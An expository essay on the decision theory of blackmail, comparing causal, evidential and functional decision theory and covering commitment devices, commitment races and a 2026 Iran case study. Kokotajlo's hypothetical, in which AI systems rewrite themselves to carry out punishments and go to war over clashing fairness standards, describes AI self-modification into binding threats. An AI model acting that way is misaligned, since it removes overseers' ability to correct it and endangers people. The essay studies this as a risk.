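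Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that a disposition must be beneficial at the time of acting. But then people should break any promise they can break secretly and quickly to their own advantage, and Gauthier meant his theory to show that keeping such promises is rational.

In another of Parfit's cases, which he took from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and knows threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does him no good, since the robber already knows he is insane. If acts were rational whenever they came from a useful disposition, burning the manuscripts would be rational too.

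These cases are convincing evidence that a useful disposition does not make the acts it produces rational. They matter less to someone deciding what sort of person to become, because Parfit agreed that people should acquire such dispositions if they can. He also granted that people might find it easier to become refusers if they believed that refusing would always be rational, but that belief could be useful and still be false.

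### What it costs to be bound

In Kavka's story, the toxin drinker's son, who works for the Pentagon, suggests ways to win the money. The drinker could promise someone who would never release him that he will drink. He could also sign a contract giving everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill him in that case. Each arrangement would give him a reason to drink that afternoon, so he could easily intend to. The billionaire's contract forbids all of them. A blackmailer cannot impose such a contract on his target, so the husband is free to bind himself to refuse by any means he can find.

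One such device is an agreement to forfeit a large sum to a friend if he ever pays a threatener. If somebody threatens him anyway, he will refuse and lose 90 more than he would have without the agreement. The agreement is worth having only if it reduces the chance of a threat from certainty to less than one in ten. It also applies to cases he never considered when he signed it, such as a threat to his child's life.

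Delegation has a similar drawback. A defender can hand the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine. Dworkin pointed out that an automatic retaliation machine makes an attack less likely by making the threat more credible, but also removes any chance of changing one's mind afterwards. Douglas Lackey argued that if an act is wrong, it must also be wrong to build a machine that will force one to do it, at least if there is a real chance that the machine will be triggered. Dworkin opposed deterrence, but he thought Lackey's argument begged the question, since anyone willing to accept some risk of retaliating for the sake of deterrence should accept the same risk from a machine.

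Staking a reputation on refusal also removes the puzzle, as Lewis noted, because it gives the defender something to protect when the time comes to act. But the resolution must then be public, and the husband can hardly announce that he will never pay to conceal an affair. A government can announce that it will never pay a ransom, but if it later gives in, it loses its credibility as well as the money. A legal ban on paying does not rely on the victim's resolve, but it may punish someone who has paid to prevent a much greater harm, and the legislature can repeal it.

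Gauthier used the drawbacks of these devices to argue for his own view. He imagined the toxin drinker spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into his mouth in the morning. If a million dollars is worth that discomfort, simply deciding to drink is better, because it achieves the same thing without the straps. This holds for anyone who can decide to drink, but Kavka and Lewis would say that a rational person can't and therefore needs the straps.

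A target whose preferences changed could keep his resolution without outside enforcement. Kavka allowed that the toxin drinker could succeed in intending to drink if he were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Similarly, if the husband's pride would make giving in feel as bad as losing another 95, he would prefer to refuse. MacIntosh proposed this kind of solution to the deterrence problem. He argued that it is rational for a person's preferences to change when having different ones would better serve the present ones, and that both intending to retaliate and retaliating are then rational in the ordinary sense.

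Lewis was less impressed by such changes. If someone implants in himself a desire that conflicts with the rest of what he wants, acting on it is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies a desire he has. Pride can also fail when the threat is large enough. If exposure would mean a loss of 500, the proud husband pays anyway and suffers the humiliation too, losing 105 in total instead of 10. People usually cannot acquire pride on demand, so this solution works best for those who already have it.

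### How often the problem arises

Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his country practised. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be pointless, but nobody could know that it was. Officers could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He was confident that this would deter the Soviet Union, since even a limited counterattack would be terrible and Soviet leaders did not act like people who were hard to deter.

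Kavka and Kenny suspected that a threat of purely vengeful retaliation must still remain as the final step if a war escalated. Lewis replied that no one could recognise the moment when only vengeance was left. Kroon was not persuaded. He thought real governments did threaten massive retaliation, perhaps inconsistently or only as a last resort.

Much of what Lewis said applies to blackmail. The husband usually won't know that the acquaintance will carry out the threat, and if he thinks the chance is below 10 per cent, he should refuse even without a resolution. He may also expect the acquaintance to demand more later, or other people to hear that he paid. In such cases refusing serves a purpose at the time, and intending to refuse is not paradoxical.

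But Lewis's solution works only if the enemy cannot make retaliation so plainly useless that an attack is safe, and a blackmailer can often make refusal useless. If he knows that the husband will refuse only when refusing is the better option, he can instruct the lawyer, keep the demand secret and ask for less than exposure would cost. The husband will then pay. Ransomware gangs can do much the same to a company without backups, because the company can see exactly what it has lost and may know that the gang's keys usually work. To deter a threatener this well prepared, the target must intend to refuse even when refusing is worse, and Kavka thought a rational person could not form that intention simply by deciding to.

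## Decision theories that refuse blackmail without a prior commitment

Kavka assumed that a rational person who has received a threat compares only what paying and refusing would cause from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) rejected this assumption in *Functional Decision Theory*. They proposed a decision theory under which a person can rationally refuse a blackmailer after the threat has arrived, without having made a vow, signed a contract or built a reputation. If they are right, a person can refuse convincingly without facing a forfeit for giving in or having a proud temperament.

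### Three ways to read one letter

In their main example, Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, it sends the target a letter, and only a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer wants the money but not the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are never wrong. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

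Soares and Fallenstein had already told the story in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), with a stock-trading AI system as the victim. A researcher demands $100 million from the system to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost it at least $150 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three people who each follow one decision theory exactly. Eve follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an act by what one would expect after learning that one had done it. Carl follows causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it would cause. Fiona follows the new theory, functional decision theory (FDT). She chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

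All three want the highest expected utility, but they disagree about what else to change when they imagine acting differently. As Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains, a follower of EDT changes a great deal of the imagined world, a follower of CDT changes as little as possible, and a follower of FDT falls somewhere in between. In symbols, let V be the value of the outcome, and let E(V | …) be its expected value given whatever follows the bar. Each of them picks the act *a* that makes one of these as large as possible:

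- Eve: E(V | letter, act = *a*)
- Carl: E(V | letter, do(act = *a*))
- Fiona: E(V | do(FDT(letter) = *a*))

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. It means setting something to a chosen value, recalculating whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else alone. Eve treats her act as evidence and revises her beliefs about everything correlated with it. Carl sets his act and recalculates only its effects. Fiona sets her procedure's answer to such a letter and recalculates everything that depends on that answer, including the blackmailer's prediction. The letter appears in her formula only as an input to the procedure, so she does not treat its arrival as fixed.

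| | What paying means | What refusing means | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve (EDT) | The letter has come, and she loses $1,000 | The letter has come, and she loses $1,000,000 | Pays |
| Carl (CDT) | The letter has come, and he loses $1,000 | The letter has come, and he loses $1,000,000 | Pays |
| Fiona (FDT) | The letter always comes, and she loses $1,000 | The letter never comes, and she loses nothing | Refuses |

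The blackmailer can foresee all three choices, so she sends letters to Eve and Carl and leaves Fiona alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Fiona and the blackmailer to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still showed 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Fiona does not think she can send a signal into the past, but she finds it equally odd to imagine refusing while the blackmailer still predicts that she will pay, because an accurate predictor does something like the same calculation she does.

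### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

A perfect predictor would never send Fiona the letter, so the case tests the theory only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer always sends the letter to people who would pay, and with probability *e* sends it to people who would refuse. Paying then costs Fiona $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs her *e* × $1,000,000 on average. Fiona should refuse as long as *e* is below 0.1 per cent.

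At 0.09 per cent, refusing costs her an average of $900, so she refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. At 0.11 per cent, the average cost is $1,100, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give "0.011%" for the case in which she pays, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost an average of only $110.

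The 0.1 per cent limit is the demand divided by the threatened harm, the same fraction as Ellsberg's critical risk. But critical risk applies to the chance of punishment after a refusal, while Fiona's limit applies to the chance that a refuser gets the letter at all. Eve and Carl pay because punishment after a refusal is certain once the program is running.

Blackmailers may also overlook some people who would have paid. Fiona then refuses if the probability that a payer receives the threat, divided by the probability that a refuser does, is greater than the harm divided by the demand. The harm divided by the demand is 1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail, 1.5 in Soares and Fallenstein's story and 10 for the husband. If payers are certain to receive the threat and refusers have only a 2 per cent chance, payers are 50 times as likely to receive it, so FDT tells the husband to refuse even after the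 acquaintance has left his letter with the lawyer.

So FDT does not recommend refusing every threat. Few human blackmailers could tell payers from refusers well enough to meet the thousandfold standard, though many might meet the standard in the husband's case. When a threatener ignores how the target would respond, payers and refusers are threatened at the same rate, and Fiona pays whenever paying would leave her better off than refusing.

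### A letter about termites

Eve can also lose money to a letter that threatens nothing. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR Blackmail, she hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other, but not both".)

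Given that the letter has come, paying would be proof that the house is sound and refusing would be proof that it is infested. Eve would much rather learn that she has lost $1,000 than that she has lost $1,000,000, so she pays. But her payment does nothing about termites:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 |
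| Someone who would refuse | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

A payer is never better off than a refuser and is worse off whenever the house is sound. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the bad news is a scandal that has a 0.4 per cent chance of being real and would cost $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A refuser loses an average of $0.6 million. A payer loses an average of $100.2 million, nearly all of it from paying the researcher when there is no scandal.

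Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases that people who know their own inclinations learn nothing new from their acts, and so have no reason to choose an act for what it would tell them. This reply does not help Eve, because the predictor has ensured that refusing would imply termites even if she already knows she is going to pay.

Carl and Fiona both refuse, but for different reasons. Carl refuses because paying cannot cause the termites to go away. Fiona refuses because if her decision procedure gave a different answer, that would change whether the letter came but not whether the house had termites. Carl believes that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which would mean that the infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona believes that if she had paid, no letter would have come. Carl's way of imagining the alternative does not hurt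 him here, but it costs him $1,000 in Mechanical Blackmail.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) argues that the problem in XOR Blackmail comes less from EDT than from deciding after taking the letter into account. Before any letter arrives, Eve can see that payers and refusers have termites equally often and that only payers lose the extra $1,000. If she chose her policy from that standpoint and stuck to it, she would refuse to pay, and she would refuse the mechanical blackmailer too. Decision theorists on LessWrong call this way of choosing "updateless", and it may explain more of Fiona's success against blackmailers than anything about decision procedures does.

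### Winning in "fair" problems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from the outcomes its followers get. Eve, who follows EDT, and Carl, who follows CDT, would both pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse the mechanical blackmailer, while Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses without a prior commitment. They also object that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind.

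No decision theory can do best in every problem, because a mind reader could always reward people for following a different one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. The standard test in philosophy is Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser can take a closed box alone or also take an open box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would take both. Eve and Fiona take only the closed box and usually leave with $1,000,000. Carl takes both because his choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and he usually leaves with $1,000.

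Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that one could also invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor rewards a way of thinking, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes people take. She would reward a CDT agent too if he predictably took one box. Similarly, the mechanical blackmailer spares anyone who would refuse to pay, whatever their reasons.

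But fairness is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, so Fiona is bound to lose and Carl might win. The game is fair by their informal definition, because the outcome depends only on what each player does, yet it is plainly rigged against Fiona. It would seem fairer to judge Carl by a game that punishes making the same choice as a copy of Carl, but they know of no general method for converting one game into the other.

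A second difficulty is what "depends on" means. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a follower of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends on what is in the closed box, which the chooser can no longer affect. Fiona would say that the contents depend on her behaviour, but that is the point in dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes writers more generally for often claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In the blackmail case, Fiona does better than Carl if the problem begins before the blackmailer makes her prediction, but Carl does better if it begins when the letter arrives.

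### Whether to pay one dollar

Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later set out FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but few academics have accepted the theory. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog counted no academic decision theorists who accept it and said that even Levinstein does not. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) is a reply defending a version of FDT, written by someone who describes himself as just barely a published decision theorist.

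Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will certainly never be in such a situation again. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. He thinks it irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because the victim has already been threatened and cannot change that. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

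The small payment makes FDT's condition for refusal much stricter, even as it makes refusal look absurd. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is more than a million times as likely to make the demand of someone who would pay as of someone who would refuse.

Schwarz thinks that whether Fiona gets better results depends on how one measures them. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer, whose error rate is 0.09 per cent, has 10,000 potential targets like Carl and 10,000 like Fiona. All the Carls get the letter and pay, losing $10 million between them. About nine of the Fionas get it and refuse, losing $9 million between them, and the rest lose nothing. The Fionas do better as a group, but among people who receive a letter, every Carl loses $1,000 and every Fiona loses $1,000,000.

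A commenter on Schwarz's essay argued that the first comparison is the right one because the situations in which CDT does better are much less likely. Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he thought it fairer to compare how the theories perform across a wide range of decisions, regardless of how people came to face them. The average is the natural measure for someone deciding what sort of person to become, or for an engineer designing an agent, but it is harder to see why one of the nine Fionas should care about it after the letter has arrived.

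Schwarz also objects that FDT can require people to make sacrifices for benefits that their own choices did not bring about. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, replies that the problem is unfair, and that if fathers and sons always follow the same theory, the followers of CDT are the ones who are never born. Schwarz had meant the link between father and son to be only probable, and in that version he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better.

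### The bomb in the box

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: people who know exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he uses a case called Bomb to argue that FDT violates this principle.

The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the person slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she had predicted from a simulation that the person would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Nobody will ever predict this person's behaviour again.

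FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, by the same reasoning it applies to the blackmailer's letter. A policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly costs $100, while a policy of taking the left-hand box loses nothing except in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor is wrong. Heighn points out that the left-hand policy is better unless people value their lives at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill would answer that this person is in the bad case and can see the bomb.

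Abram Demski, a researcher in the same tradition as Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in a comment on MacAskill's essay that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before anyone saw the boxes. Since the story mentions the predictor's error rate, he thinks its other possible outcomes should count. MacAskill had objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Someone who expected to prefer avocado but, after tasting both, prefers hummus should obviously have hummus. Demski answered that the best policy at the outset was to eat whichever one turned out to taste better. His approach lets evidence change a choice, but only in ways that one would have approved in advance.

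Guaranteed Payoffs is very plausible, but accepting it already commits someone to the view that Fiona should pay once she knows that the program is running. *Pragmatic FDT* argues that decision theory becomes game theory whenever predictors act on what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. On that view, we should expect a good strategy to look irrational in the rare case where it fails. But Lewis and Parfit would say that following it in that case really is irrational.

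### What it means for a procedure to give a different answer

To apply FDT, Fiona has to ask what would happen if her procedure paid, when in fact it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a mathematical function, so this is like asking what would follow if 6,288 and 1,048 added up to something other than 7,336. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction, so supposing that Fiona's procedure pays would imply both that the letter comes and that it doesn't.

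Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out such dependencies is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They reply that mathematicians can reason about unproven conjectures that may well be false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjectures are true, whereas Fiona may already know that FDT tells her to refuse.

Schwarz wonders why Fiona could not suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is false but possible. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar repair and finds that it turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. If smoking were harmless, but a gene made people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer, learning that one was the kind of person who smokes would be bad news. Under the repaired theory, people should then give up smoking, even though this would not protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT partly to avoid that result.

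It can also be unclear whether two things are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the two machines compute different things, but if it means "positive" in that country, they compute the same thing and write it differently. He thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is correct, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running someone's decision procedure.

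Most real blackmailers do not model anyone's reasoning in detail, and this matters more to their victims. MacAskill observes that a predictor could do better than chance at Newcomb's problem just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Similarly, an acquaintance might threaten the husband because most well-paid married men pay up. On the most natural reading of FDT, that prediction does not depend on the husband's own procedure, so he should pay, just as Carl would. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers another reading, on which the men who paid in the past were also following a procedure, and if the husband imagines giving a different answer, he must imagine that they did too. It calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and leaves the question open. Until someone settles it, FDT gives a clear reason to refuse only when the threatener knows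 the target well.

### Getting the same result by other means

MacAskill thinks people can get most of what they want from FDT by using CDT to assess characters as well as acts. Much like Lewis and Parfit, he concludes that being disposed to refuse may be best even when paying is the right act.

Schwarz would rather change what people want. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT but care about others, and a vengeful streak would protect it from blackmail as well as FDT could. Like the husband's pride, this streak would make the agent prefer to refuse. This approach avoids the trouble about mathematical falsehoods, but it is less selective than FDT. A man who refuses out of pride will refuse even a blackmailer who picks victims at random, when refusing doesn't protect him, whereas Fiona would pay.

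In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that a follower of CDT who expects to face blackmail has good reason to commit to refusing it, so followers of FDT have no clear advantage in acquiring resources. A reader objected that if followers of CDT do best by committing to act like followers of FDT, that would vindicate FDT. DiGiovanni replied that an agent benefits from being someone whom others observe and treat better as a result, but not from doing what would have been useful only if others could have observed it. A follower of CDT can therefore make a commitment when others can observe it and keep following CDT when they can't.

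*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the remaining disagreement about blackmail concerns only agents who have already received a threat and never had a chance to commit themselves, such as an AI system that someone blackmails the moment it is created. The essay argues that refusing makes sense for them only on some unusual view of reality. On such a view, there might be other branches of the world where refusal prevents the threat, refusing now might make it the case that no threat was ever made, or the person deciding might really be an abstract computation that also determines what the blackmailer does. The essay is sympathetic to these views but argues that defenders of FDT should say openly which they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory requires no particular metaphysics, only a willingness to compare imaginary worlds. That gives Fiona a way to decide,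 but it does not explain why the imaginary worlds should matter to her once she has received the letter.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a way around the argument. People can agree that refusing is irrational once a threat has come, and still resolve beforehand always to do what it would have been good to commit to. According to the essay, people who keep this resolution, out of something like loyalty to their past selves, make the same choices as FDT, even in Bomb. The essay leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution with a bomb in front of them. It compares the resolution to deciding in the evening to get up early, but Kavka's point about the toxin applies here too, since people who get up early usually still have a reason to do so in the morning.

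The threatener can use any of these methods too. DiGiovanni considers two parties who both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, so that neither can gain by committing itself first. Each then has a reason to demand a lot if it expects the other to back down, and if both do so, the result is a damaging conflict. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. One party may reason that the other has committed itself to refusing large demands, so it had better make a small one. But the other can use the same reasoning to commit itself to a large demand, expecting the first to adapt. Because some opponents may already have done this, DiGiovanni warns that it is risky to insist on fair terms with everyone. Fiona's calculation likewise implies that she should sometimes pay if enough threateners make their threats whatever they predict, because refusing then no longer keeps the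 letters away.

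## Threateners who are not deterred, and ways of conceding without rewarding them

A refusal deters a threatener only if he would act differently if he foresaw it. It comes too late to stop an acquaintance who has already left his letter with the lawyer, and a swindler who knows nothing about his targets can't foresee it. Someone else might understand the target's policy and make the demand anyway, because he decided long ago to ignore how targets respond. A target who refuses any of these people suffers the full punishment without having deterred the threat.

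Being better at prediction does not protect the target and can even hurt it. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which a person and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person exactly. The person knows this, so she writes 9, expecting the program to predict the 9 and write 1, which it does. If she had expected the program to write 5 whatever she did, she would have written 5 too.

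### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes what happens when everybody tries to be the player who writes 9. One example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose a crash costs each driver 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other swerves, to lose 1 rather than 100. Each driver therefore wants to throw out his wheel first, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

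Kokotajlo uses both "bullies" and "cowards" for agents that judge acts purely by their expected consequences and ignore how the options came about. They will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they adapt to whatever incentives other agents have set up. Reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check, since even a coward won't give in if it expects this to attract more bullies. But when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can take most of what is available.

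Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on how much it has learned about the others' commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on clock time. An agent that studies its rivals before committing may find that it can only adapt to their commitments. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows least and is most likely to make a mistake.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can be a mistake. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Both regard a demand for more than a fair split as bullying, but they use different standard definitions of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions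 can recommend different splits. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war although neither set out to extort anything.

One objection is that people seldom fight ruinous wars over commitments. Kokotajlo replies that this is partly because people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and the threat was harmless only because she couldn't have carried it out. A machine that can rewrite its own code might be able to make itself carry out such a threat. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

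Some defenders of FDT and similar theories reply that a target can ignore when a threatener made its commitment. The target can work out which response it would want threateners to foresee, and give that response whether it learns of the commitment before or after making its own decision. If a driver is known to do this, an opposing driver gains nothing by throwing out her own steering wheel in front of him.

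But the threatener can ignore the target's policy for the same reasons, which is how DiGiovanni's two parties came into conflict. Something else has to determine which side gives way. Targets might have an advantage because they can cooperate with each other against threateners, but threateners may have advantages too, and nobody has shown that targets always have the greater advantage.

A waiting period could prevent some crashes. Under one proposal, a commitment becomes binding only a fixed time after it is announced, and until then everyone can read the other announcements and withdraw their own. Two drivers who had both announced that they would not swerve could then back out. However, somebody has to enforce the delay, and without further rules the drivers may race to be the last to withdraw.

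### Whether it pays to become a rock

Decision theorists on LessWrong sometimes compare an unresponsive threatener to a rock with a demand painted on it. When a real boulder rolls towards a car, the driver should swerve, since refusing to swerve would not deter boulders. But if drivers always swerve for boulders, a threatener has a reason to make itself as much like a boulder as it can.

One answer is that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for an agent that turned itself into one because it expected drivers to swerve. The same test would count an agent's cruelty as a threat if the agent became cruel for profit, and it has the same weakness here, since the driver may not be able to tell the difference. Suppose she meets one natural boulder a year, and that swerving does her 1 unit of harm and crashing does 100. If she can't tell natural boulders from artificial ones,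 she should keep swerving unless this attracts more than 99 artificial ones a year.

Companies can get some of the benefit of being a rock without changing themselves by sending a representative who has no authority to negotiate, such as a customer service agent whose job is to reject complaints. Schelling recommended much the same device to negotiators who want to protect themselves from threats. A customer can reason that she is really dealing with the company, which chose to give its staff no discretion and might reconsider if enough customers left, but she can't make it reconsider on her own.

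How well a rock does depends on whom it meets. Suppose all other drivers swerve for rocks, and when two of these flexible drivers meet, they toss a coin to decide who swerves. The winner gets 5 and the loser −1, an average of 2. If 1 per cent of drivers are rocks, another rock can expect 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 per encounter, while a flexible driver can expect 1.97. If 5 per cent are rocks, a rock can expect to lose 0.25, while a flexible driver can still expect to gain 1.85. The two do equally well when about 3 per cent of drivers are rocks. Becoming a rock is therefore advantageous as long as few others do it and nearly everyone else gives way.

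### Iran as an example

*Iran and FDT*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2026, treats Iran as the real state that comes closest to never giving in to threats, and argues that this has served Iran very badly. The essay appeared during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Xinhua, *Timeline*, 2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

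According to *Iran and FDT*, refusal deters only a threatener that acts as a single rational agent, and the American government does not. Administrations change every four or eight years, know little about Iran, and may each persuade themselves that Iran will give in this time. Iran's past defiance then loses much of its deterrent value, and Iran still suffers the punishment.

Events since then mostly support this argument. On 21 March President Trump threatened to attack Iran's energy infrastructure unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then postponed the attack twice. Vice President Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in November's midterm elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Trump admitted that the war had raised costs, but said he would "do it again". His successors may draw a different lesson, but that would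 not help Iran now.

The essay also argues that Iran's posture grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, not a deliberate commitment, and that Iran's rulers fear losing power if they seem to submit. This is plausible, but it would not by itself make refusal less effective. A threatener who expects Iran to refuse has the same reason to hold back whether Iran is guided by game theory or fear. The essay's better point is that outsiders who see Iran's stubbornness as irrational are tempted to "fix" it by interfering in the country's politics.

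Iran does make concessions. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. In April 2026 it rejected a 15-point American peace plan, but it sent back ten points of its own and agreed to a ceasefire two days later. Under a memorandum reached in June, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) attributes these terms to American officials who read the draft to journalists.

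The memorandum does support the essay's remaining argument, that Iran's adversaries are not only blackmailers but also have real interests in Iran's nuclear programme and its armed allies abroad. A policy of never conceding can therefore rule out trades that would benefit both sides. An American official told The Jerusalem Post (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*) that Trump would make concessions on sanctions in return for progress on nuclear issues.

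But so far the two sides have not completed such a trade. In July American forces struck Iran again in retaliation for attacks on commercial ships in the strait, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). By late August the United States had imposed new sanctions and talks had stalled. On 9 November Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reported that Trump was hinting at a diplomatic way to avoid another round of fighting. Three days later Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Iran's foreign minister had already said he saw no need to meet the Americans "at this stage".

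It is hard to tell from this how well defiance has served Iran. The war killed its leader, and sanctions and bombing have devastated its economy. Yet it still has nuclear material, and closing the strait hurt the president who had attacked it. The essay compares Iran with an imaginary Iran that hired lobbyists and looked harmless until it was strong, as China did under Deng Xiaoping, but nobody knows how the United States and Israel would have treated that Iran.

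A commenter on *Iran and FDT* objected that FDT recommends refusal only against threateners who simulate the target well, a condition the commenter thought "almost never applies". Iran's troubles are therefore evidence against always refusing, but not against FDT, which would often have recommended bargaining.

### Conceding some of the time

Always giving in to threateners who are not deterred rewards them, but a target who never gives in will sometimes suffer the threatened harm. Yudkowsky suggested a compromise in a work of fiction, using the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposed split. Suppose the players have $10 to split and the responder thinks an even split is fair. When the proposer offers less than $5, the responder accepts with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better on average by offering $5.

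If the offer is $4, the proposer keeps $6 whenever the responder accepts. If the responder accepts with a probability of 5/6, the proposer gets an average of 6 × 5/6 = $5, which is exactly what an even split would have brought. So the responder accepts slightly less often than that. More generally, an unfair offer of *x* dollars calls for a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*):

| Offer | Chance of acceptance is just under | Proposer's average is just under | Responder's average is just under |
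|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A responder who rejected every offer below $5 would also make the even split the proposer's best offer, but would get nothing whenever the proposer offered less. The random rule usually leads to a deal, and it does not depend on why the offer is low. A proposer who has irrevocably committed to offering $4 faces the same odds as one who offers it on a whim, so the commitment gains her nothing.

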